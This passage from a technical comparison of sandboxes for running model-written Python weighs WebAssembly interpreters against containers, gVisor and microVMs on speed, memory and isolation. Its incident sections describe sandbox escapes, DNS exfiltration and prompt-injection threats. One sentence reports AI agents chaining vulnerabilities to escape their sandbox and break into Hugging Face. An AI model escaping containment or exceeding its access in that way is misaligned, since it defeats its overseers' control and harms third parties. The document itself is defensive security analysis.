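In this table, "host function" means that the Python code can do the task only if the application supplies a function for it.

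| Task | Pyodide | CPython for WASI | MicroPython | Monty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary with pandas | Yes | Only with a special build | No | No |
| Chart | Yes, with Matplotlib | By writing the image as text | By writing the image as text | By writing the image as text |
| HTTP request | Yes in a browser, with restrictions | Host function | Host function | Host function |
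| Project's test suite | Often, with some tests skipped | Sometimes, if it is pure Python | Rarely | No |
| git command | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler | Only as a library | Only if built in | Only if built in | No |
| Model training | Small models | Only with a special build | No | No |

**Summaries and charts.** These two tasks fail outside Pyodide mainly because packages are missing, so a suitable build could make them work in CPython for WASI. The monthly totals don't need pandas, because the standard library can read the file and add up the rows. A model can also draw a simple bar chart without Matplotlib by writing SVG, a text format that describes shapes, or it can return twelve numbers and let the application draw the chart.

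Memory may be the tighter limit for large files. A table with 10 million rows and 20 numeric columns takes 1.6 GB at 8 bytes per number. Sorting or joining it can require a second copy, which brings the total to 3.2 GB, not counting the interpreter and any temporary results. The same work on an ordinary server might need no special care.

**HTTP requests.** When Pyodide runs in a browser, its version of `requests` passes each request to the browser, according to Pyodide's compatibility page from April 2024. The browser applies its rules for web pages, so the request fails if a site that publishes exchange rates doesn't allow other sites' pages to read its data. The same Python code would work on a server. At that time, the Pyodide team had not tested `requests` in Node.js. The simplest design for all four interpreters is a host function that only fetches the exchange rates and returns them.

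**Test suites.** Pyodide's collection already included pytest, the usual tool for running tests, in 2024, and about 60 projects were testing their packages against Pyodide by spring 2025. An agent could run pytest in Pyodide to check a change to a project written mostly in pure Python, but it should look at how many tests the project skips. If 40 of 200 tests start processes and the project skips them on Emscripten, a successful run covers only the other 160. Monty can't install pytest, and it also rejects relative imports, which many projects use to connect their own files.

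**git and compilers.** `git status` starts a separate program, so a better wheel cannot make it work. The application could supply a host function that runs git, but git would then run outside the sandbox with the host's access. The developer would have to limit git's arguments and the folders it can use with the same care that `run_sql`, the broad database function, requires. A container is a better fit for an agent that regularly needs git and a shell.

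A compiler has the same problem if Python has to start it as a program, but it can work as a library inside the interpreter's process. Willison's Luau package does this. Python passes it the source code as a string, and the library compiles and runs that code in the same WebAssembly sandbox. Packaging a compiler this way makes that compiler available, but it doesn't let the agent run build scripts in general, because they usually start many programs in turn.

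**Model training.** Pyodide's 2024 collection included scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM, which can train small models on tables of data. They can easily handle a forecast from three years of monthly sales. The collection did not include PyTorch or TensorFlow, the main libraries for neural networks.

Even with a PyTorch wheel, memory and processing power would limit training. Training with Adam, a common method, requires storing four numbers for each of a model's parameters: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes each, these take 16 bytes per parameter, so 4 GiB holds at most about 268 million parameters, with no room left for the data or the interpreter. Training would also run on one processor thread without a GPU.

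### How a model can work around the limits

A developer can tell the model what the sandbox offers before the model writes any code. For the monthly totals, the developer might name the Python version, list the available packages, explain that subprocesses and threads don't work, and describe the `monthly_sales` function. This adds a few lines of text to every request. Pydantic also publishes detailed pages on how Monty differs from CPython, partly for agents debugging a failed program.

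The other method is to let the program fail and show the model the error. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, argued that Monty's lack of classes wasn't a real problem, because a model can read the error and try a different approach. In May he had Claude Code examine a newer version. The resulting report, *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026), found that unsupported features generally produced clean, structured errors.

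It also matters whether a program fails before or after it starts running. Pydantic's *Python language / parser* explains that Monty rejects unsupported syntax before it runs any code. If a program saves six reports and then uses `del`, Monty rejects it before any report is saved, so the model can safely start again. If the program instead imports a missing module halfway through, some reports may already exist when it fails, so starting again may not be safe.

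Retries help only when the model has an error to read. Suppose the model writes a program that totals sales, and gives its sale class a `__bool__` method so that cancelled sales count as false. In CPython, the test `if sale:` would leave out cancelled sales. Monty ignores the method and treats every sale as true, so the program would include cancelled sales in the total without raising an error. Pydantic documents this difference, which is worth including in the model's instructions.

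Retries also take time. If one more call to the model takes three seconds, a single failed import loses more time than Monty saves by starting faster than Pyodide. A small interpreter is therefore a better choice when most programs succeed on the first attempt. Talk Python, a programming podcast, quotes Monty's creator as "amazed by how much LLMs just don't need classes". This is his impression, and he has a stake in the product. His team has since added classes.

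Willison describes what models can do after an error, and Pydantic compares speed, but neither measures how these limits affect task success. A developer choosing between interpreters would learn more by running the same hundred tasks in each sandbox and in ordinary Python, then comparing how many succeed and how many model calls they take. The test should also check the answers, because a program can run without an error and still give a wrong total, for example by including cancelled sales.

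## When is a container or virtual machine the better choice?

An agent that needs git, a shell or a GPU should get a container or a virtual machine, because a Python interpreter in WebAssembly can't provide them. The code that calculates the monthly totals could run in any of these sandboxes, so the developer has to compare them on security, speed and memory.

### What an attacker has to break

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes for coding agents by where the boundary lies. A container shares the host's kernel, a microVM has its own, and WebAssembly puts the boundary inside a runtime. gVisor falls between a container and a microVM.

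| Boundary | What the model's Python can call | What must fail before the host is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter in Wasmtime | The host functions that the application supplies | Wasmtime's compiler or runtime, or one of those functions |
| Container | The host's kernel | That kernel, or the container's configuration |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute for the kernel | gVisor, and then the limits on gVisor's own process |
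| MicroVM | A kernel that serves only this workload | The program that runs the virtual machine, or the processor's support for it |

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in any call that the container is allowed to use can expose the host. In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to escape from the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine.

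WebAssembly is harder to rank. An interpreter that imports a few dozen host functions exposes much less to an attacker than a kernel does. But the WebAssembly guest often shares a process with the application, so a single escape can expose the application's passwords. An attacker who escapes from a microVM reaches the virtual machine monitor's process, which the operator can confine separately.

Most of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists use one of the heavier boundaries. Twelve give each workload its own kernel, seven share the host's kernel, one offers both containers and microVMs, and only two use a language runtime such as WebAssembly or V8. The list probably understates WebAssembly's popularity, because Prasakis was looking for alternatives to his own microVM sandbox for coding agents, which need a shell. Even so, the hosted sandbox listed under the name of Deno, a V8-based runtime,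 is a microVM.

### Starting a bare function

Many claims about WebAssembly's speed come from tests with tiny compiled programs. In *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) started three small Rust programs 1,000 times each in Wasmtime and in Firecracker. Firecracker's average start time depended on whether the test had already set up the virtual machine's network adapter and other parts.

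| Program | Wasmtime | Firecracker, already configured | Firecracker, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 5.6 ms | 30.1 ms | 94.1 ms |
| Draws a Mandelbrot set | 16.9 ms | 30.3 ms | 94.2 ms |
| Filters an image | 188.0 ms | 31.1 ms | 96.3 ms |

Wasmtime was slowest on the image program because its time includes compiling the module, which contains a large image library. The researchers had already compiled the code in the Firecracker images. An agent service can also compile its Python interpreter in advance. In *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026), compiling in advance made WebAssembly functions start about eight times faster, although native programs still started sooner.

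The Firecracker figures are also better than a typical agent would get, because the guests were unikernels, which combine one program with only the parts of an operating system it needs. A microVM with ordinary Linux and Python has more to load.

How much faster WebAssembly starts than a container depends on the test. *Kirin* (2026) describes a system that manages web services as WebAssembly guests and started a minimal service in 85 ms on average, compared with 339 ms for Docker. Its slowest starts took about 90 ms, compared with 454 ms for Docker. In *Lumos* (2025), precompiled WebAssembly had at most 16% lower cold-start latency than containers, but that measurement included the time to run the function, which makes a difference in start-up time look smaller.

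Companies that sell microVMs also quote short times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a figure of under 200 ms for E2B, a hosted service that uses Firecracker. Hugging Face's documentation says that virtual machines from Blaxel, another hosted service, resume from hibernation in under 25 ms. Both are best read as vendors' figures, and resuming a machine that is already set up is easier than starting a new one.

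### Starting Python

The start-up time of an empty Rust function is a poor guide to that of an agent's sandbox, which has to load a Python interpreter and often several packages. The closest comparison is still Pydantic's, which gives 16 ms for Python in Wasmtime, about 200 ms for Docker and nearly three seconds for Pyodide in Deno. If those promotional figures are roughly right, Python in Wasmtime starts faster than a container, but Pyodide in Deno starts much more slowly.

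For data work, importing packages can take longer than starting the sandbox. A service can avoid repeating the imports by using a memory snapshot. It starts a sandbox, imports pandas, saves the sandbox's memory, and restores a copy for each new request. Keeping a snapshot for every combination of packages would take a lot of storage. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that chooses a small set of snapshots for a given amount of storage. The system prepared sandboxes 6.3 times faster than using one large image with everything installed, and three times faster than making snapshots for individual requests.

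Snapshots make start-up time alone a weaker reason to choose WebAssembly. A service can also keep a few containers or microVMs running and assign one to each new customer.

How much start-up time matters depends on how long the whole job takes. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that setting up a container or a microVM can be out of proportion to a Python call that runs for 50 ms. With Docker's average start-up time of 339 ms in the Kirin test, such a call would take 389 ms in total, 87% of it start-up. But if the model first spends three seconds writing the program, cutting start-up to Kirin's 85 ms shortens the user's wait by only about 7%. Fast starts matter most to an application that runs thousands of short programs without calling a model each time.

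### Running speed

Once a compiled program is running, WebAssembly is usually somewhat slower than native code:

- Fiasco and colleagues found that Wasmtime took 7% longer than Firecracker to draw the Mandelbrot set and 47% longer to filter the image.
- *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 24% on Linux for a set of numerical programs, using a small runtime called WAMR.
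- *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* gives a rough estimate that native code runs 1.5 times as fast.
- In *Lumos*, precompiled functions that were already loaded took at most 1.1 times as long as in containers.

Heavy computation can run much more slowly in WebAssembly than in a container. In the Kirin tests, multiplying matrices took 3.55 times as long on average as in Docker. But for a service that only returned a greeting, Kirin handled about three times as many requests as Docker, even though it created a new guest for each request. The researchers conclude that Docker remains the better choice for long jobs that depend heavily on the processor or memory.

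Comparisons with containers give mixed results for file access. Kirin handled nearly twice as many requests as Docker when the service read a file, but *Roadrunner* (2025) found that functions ran more slowly than in containers when they used the host's files through WASI. The example in *Roadrunner* also resized an image, so it did more than read a file. For the monthly totals, the application can pass in the spreadsheet and avoid most WASI file calls.

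These tests used programs compiled directly to WebAssembly, without the overhead of a Python interpreter. *Bringing Managed Language Support to WebAssembly with External Library Linking* (2026) compared CPython in WasmEdge, another WebAssembly runtime, with ordinary CPython. On average, Python in WasmEdge was 647 times slower on computation, 500 times slower on input and output, and 386 times slower on memory-heavy work. Checking 1,024 JSON documents took 63 seconds instead of 0.09.

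Those numbers are a poor guide to Wasmtime's speed. WasmEdge can either interpret a module or compile it first, and in *Lumos* interpreted functions ran up to 55 times slower than containers. A gap of several hundred times suggests that WasmEdge was interpreting the Python interpreter, and perhaps that something else was slow too. Wasmtime compiles the interpreter to machine code, so the penalty should be far smaller. The result is a good reason to time one real job before choosing a runtime.

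The same researchers avoid the slowdown by leaving Python outside WebAssembly. In their system, WALL-E, a WebAssembly guest sends requests over HTTP to a native Python service. This added about two milliseconds per call in small tests. They recommend it for trusted libraries and not for untrusted code, because the Python runs with only the protection its host provides. An application could run model-written code this way only if the Python service had its own strong sandbox, and the WebAssembly guest would then add little.

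gVisor's costs depend heavily on what the program does. Simple arithmetic makes few system calls, so gVisor rarely has to act. *Sandlock* warns of compatibility and speed problems with build tools, which rely on details of how the kernel behaves.

### Memory and density

WebAssembly's advantage is less clear for memory. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) ran the same small control program for a mobile network directly on a machine, in a container and in WebAssembly. The program used 9.7 MB when it ran directly, about 28 MB in a container (2.93 times as much) and about 32 MB in WebAssembly (3.28 times as much). However, WebAssembly used less processor time than the container.

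Containers for agents can also be fairly small. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 of them at once would take about 100 GB, or 5% of the memory on a 2 TB server. Few agent services would need WebAssembly just to fit that many sandboxes on such a machine.

WebAssembly has a clearer advantage in storage. The modules in *Roadrunner* were 3.19 MB, compared with about 77 MB for the Docker images. But many containers can share one image. The 512 containers shared a 1.1 GB image, whereas an earlier collection of coding tasks with a separate environment for each task needed 6 TB.

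A program's data often takes up more memory than the sandbox adds. If the model's program loads a spreadsheet that takes 500 MB in memory, it needs that much in any sandbox. A few megabytes of sandbox overhead matter only when a service keeps thousands of small programs loaded, each with little data.

Kirin created about 720 new services in a minute, compared with 180 for Docker. This rate gives little indication of how many services can run at the same time, but it is the more useful measure of density for a service that starts and discards one interpreter for each program.

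### Why projects changed their sandboxes

Several projects left Pyodide or put something around it after researchers reported escapes. The reasons they gave vary, and some gave none.

n8n, the workflow tool, added a way to run ordinary Python in separate processes called task runners. It was optional from version 1.111.0 and became the default in 2.0.0, according to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*. The advisory credits the new runner with "a more secure isolation model". That makes security the stated advantage, although it doesn't show why n8n's developers began the work.

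Grist's move of Pyodide to Deno was plainly a security fix, although compatibility still favours Pyodide on machines where gVisor doesn't run.

When Hugging Face added Pyodide to smolagents, it advertised that users needed neither Docker nor local execution, and called the feature an initial version with known limitations. Tokarev and Pearl list the feature's later removal among the results of their disclosures. That suggests a security motive, but it is the researchers' account, and they quote no explanation from Hugging Face.

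LangChain archived langchain-sandbox on 14 January 2026. On the project's page, LangChain says it no longer maintains the package and recommends sandbox services or model providers' code tools instead. The provider of a hosted sandbox maintains it, but also receives any customer data the code processes, such as a spreadsheet.

| Project | What changed | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Ordinary Python in task runners replaced Pyodide | More secure isolation, according to its advisory |
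| Grist | Pyodide moved to Deno, and gVisor stayed available | Security |
| smolagents | Hugging Face removed the Pyodide option | None quoted, but it followed a security report |
| langchain-sandbox | LangChain archived it and recommended hosted sandboxes | No longer maintained |
| Terrarium | Cohere archived it with one flaw unfixed | None quoted |
| MCP Run Python | Pydantic archived it and wrote Monty | No safe way to run it at an acceptable speed |

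None of these statements mentions missing packages. Pyodide's limits may have made some of the decisions easier, but the record doesn't show it.

### n8n's new runner also failed

After n8n left WebAssembly, its task runner restricted Python from inside the interpreter, as the Pyodide version had, and two flaws in those restrictions became public within about six weeks of each other.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), published on 18 January, describes a flaw in n8n that let a logged-in user with basic permissions run any Python code. In internal mode, where n8n starts the code runner itself, the user could take over the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the runner has its own container, and the user's code stayed inside it. Versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2 fix the flaw.

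JFrog, which reported this flaw, scored its severity at 8.5, and the US vulnerability database scored it at 9.9. The scores differ only because the two organizations rated the difficulty of the attack differently. By November the EPSS estimate of the chance of an attack within 30 days was about 9%, compared with 0.06% for Wasmtime's Winch bug. That gap fits attackers' general preference for flaws they can exploit with only a few lines of Python and a user account.

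The second flaw followed on 25 February. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* says that the runner did not adequately restrict some of Python's built-in objects, so a user who could edit workflows could read files or run code on the machine. Internal mode again put the whole host at risk. In external mode, the attacker might reach other tasks on the same runner. Versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 fix the flaw, so operators who had upgraded in January had to upgrade again.

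In both cases the separate container, not the restrictions on Python, limited the damage. NVD describes internal mode as the default for runners, while GCVE gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, so operators should check which mode they use. The February flaw also shows why one container shared by all customers is not enough. If two customers share a runner, code from one may still reach the other's data.

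### When a virtual machine shares too much

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, can run its work in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The user chooses which folders to connect. But the application gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, and relied on the virtual machine's kernel to hide everything except the chosen folders from the agent. The Hacker News reported that researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in that kernel to gain full control of the virtual machine, and could then read and change the user's files across the Mac.

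The attack reached the files without breaking the virtual machine monitor, because the host had already shared them with the guest. An application makes a similar mistake when it gives a WASI guest a preopened directory that is too broad. Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the shared file system read-only. With the first setting, an attacker who controlled the guest's kernel would find only those folders.

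Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people running local sessions were affected. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix, according to The Hacker News. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, but users who choose to run it locally remain exposed. Updating the guest's kernel would remove this flaw, but the researchers expect others like it, so changing the shared folder is the better fix.

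The sandbox mode of Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service for running agents' code, was supposed to have no network access but still allowed DNS lookups, which turn names such as a website's into network addresses. A lookup can carry information to whoever runs the server that answers it. The security company BeyondTrust showed that code in the sandbox could use these lookups to send data out and receive commands, The Hacker News reported.

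Amazon considers the DNS lookups intended behaviour. It advises customers who need complete isolation to run the sandbox in VPC mode, which puts it in a private network they control, and to filter DNS there. How much an attacker could steal also depended on the access the customer had given the interpreter. If the sandbox had no permission to read stored files, an attacker could steal little beyond the current job's data.

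NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also advises limiting DNS to trusted servers. It treats network limits as mandatory for agents and a separate kernel only as recommended. That order makes sense for the monthly totals, because an attacker who can send the sales figures out through planted instructions doesn't need to attack a kernel.

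Network limits can fail too. Prasakis cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found and combined several vulnerabilities to leave their sandbox, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. A Python interpreter in Wasmtime has an advantage here because, if the application supplies no network or DNS function, the Python program has no permitted lookup to misuse and the operator has no filter to configure.

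### Projects that chose WebAssembly

Some companies are moving towards WebAssembly for agents. Akamai, which runs a worldwide network for delivering web content, offers a preview of a service in which the agent runs as a WebAssembly guest. The code the agent writes runs in a restricted JavaScript or Python runtime nested inside that guest, according to Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code*.

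The service blocks outgoing connections by default and enforces limits that neither the agent nor its code can raise. The nested runtime keeps model-written code away from the agent's state, and the WebAssembly sandbox keeps both the code and the agent away from Akamai's other customers. If hostile Python escaped from the nested runtime, it would still be inside the WebAssembly sandbox, but it could presumably do whatever the agent was allowed to do.

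Akamai argues that this avoids the "heavy overhead and latency" of containers and microVMs, but gives no measurements with that claim. The independent results above support it better for starting small guests than for running long calculations. The preview also suits short jobs, since each step has to finish in about a minute. An agent that builds a large program or runs a long test suite would need something else.

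Microsoft's Wassette, introduced in August 2025, lets agents load tools as WebAssembly components and run them in Wasmtime without access to files or the network unless someone grants it. Cloudflare runs its customers' Python in Pyodide. Willison uses his MicroPython package for the code tool in Datasette Agent, which answers questions about databases. In each case the developer decides in advance which functions the code needs, so the lack of a full operating system is less of a limitation.

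WebAssembly can also run a virtual machine. Willison (2026) described trynix.dev, a website that uses WebAssembly to run an emulated Linux computer in the browser. It can load any package from the past 13 years of Nix, a large software collection, and gives the user a working shell. In principle, this removes many of the compatibility limits, including the lack of subprocesses. But the browser has to emulate another processor instruction by instruction, so training a model or building a large project would be slow.

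### Combining the layers

A developer can put WebAssembly inside one of the heavier boundaries. For the monthly totals, the application could start a microVM for customer 17 and run Wasmtime inside it, with a new Python interpreter for each program. Each layer does a different job:

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Restrictions inside Python | Catch accidental use of a forbidden module |
| WebAssembly | Confines memory access and limits the program to the supplied functions |
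| Separate process | Keeps the application's passwords out of reach and lets the operator limit memory or kill the program |
| Container or gVisor | Restricts files, network and system calls for everything inside |
| MicroVM | Gives the workload its own kernel |

If hostile Python escapes from Wasmtime in this design, it reaches a microVM that contains one customer's spreadsheet. It would need a second flaw, in the virtual machine monitor, to reach anything else. Wasmtime also makes the microVM harder to attack, because Python running in Wasmtime can't call the guest's kernel directly.

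Putting many interpreters in one microVM also saves start-up time. If the customer's session runs 20 programs, starting a new microVM for each one, at 94.1 ms, would take about 1.9 seconds. Starting one microVM and 20 interpreters, at Pydantic's 16 ms each, would take about 0.4 seconds. The 94.1 ms figure is for Firecracker running a unikernel, so a Linux guest would probably increase the difference.

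An extra layer doesn't have to slow the program much either. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* tested WebAssembly inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps other software from reading what runs there. WebAssembly slowed the programs by 22% to 24%, and moving the WebAssembly version into the protected area added only 1.4%. This is evidence about speed rather than containment, since a trusted execution environment mainly protects the program from the machine around it.

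Hyperlight Wasm, which Microsoft announced in March 2025, is a more tightly combined design. It runs WebAssembly guests in very small virtual machines that have no operating system, so there is no guest kernel to start. A lighter option on Linux is restricting the process that contains Wasmtime. *Sandlock* describes a tool for this that needs no administrator rights and aims to start in under 10 ms. The process still uses the host's kernel, so this option gives less protection than a microVM.

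Extra layers add little protection when they share a weakness. If the application supplies a `run_sql` function that can read every customer's records, Wasmtime, gVisor and the microVM will all let the query through, because the developer allowed that access. The layers also don't protect a folder that each one shares with the next. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and supplying them only for requests that need them, so that code that escapes can reach fewer of them.

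More layers also mean more maintenance, because the operator has to update Wasmtime, the guest's kernel and the virtual machine monitor separately. Some people respond to inconvenience by using no sandbox at all. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. A company that hosts the sandbox can hide the maintenance from its users, but a sandbox that people install themselves has to be easy enough to use that they leave it on.

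The table below assumes that the operator keeps each component up to date and supplies only the data and network access the job needs.

| Workload | Main threat | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Short calculations for one trusted user | The model's mistakes | Python in Wasmtime, with limits on time and memory |
| Short calculations for many customers | Planted instructions, or a hostile customer | Python in Wasmtime, in a separate restricted process or microVM for each customer |
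| A chart that only the user needs to see | Theft of the user's other data | Pyodide in the browser, with its own origin and a strict network policy |
| Data analysis with pandas | Planted instructions in a file | gVisor or a microVM, using ordinary Python |
| A coding agent with git, a shell and tests | Hostile code in a project | A microVM that shares only the project's folder |
| Model training on a GPU | Theft of data or credentials | A virtual machine with its own GPU, and no other customer's data |
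| WebAssembly modules that strangers upload | Compiler bugs that the attacker can choose | Wasmtime inside a microVM, with limits on compilation |
| A quick action in an existing application, run thousands of times | Hostile input, with start-up time as the main cost | Python in Wasmtime with a few narrow host functions |
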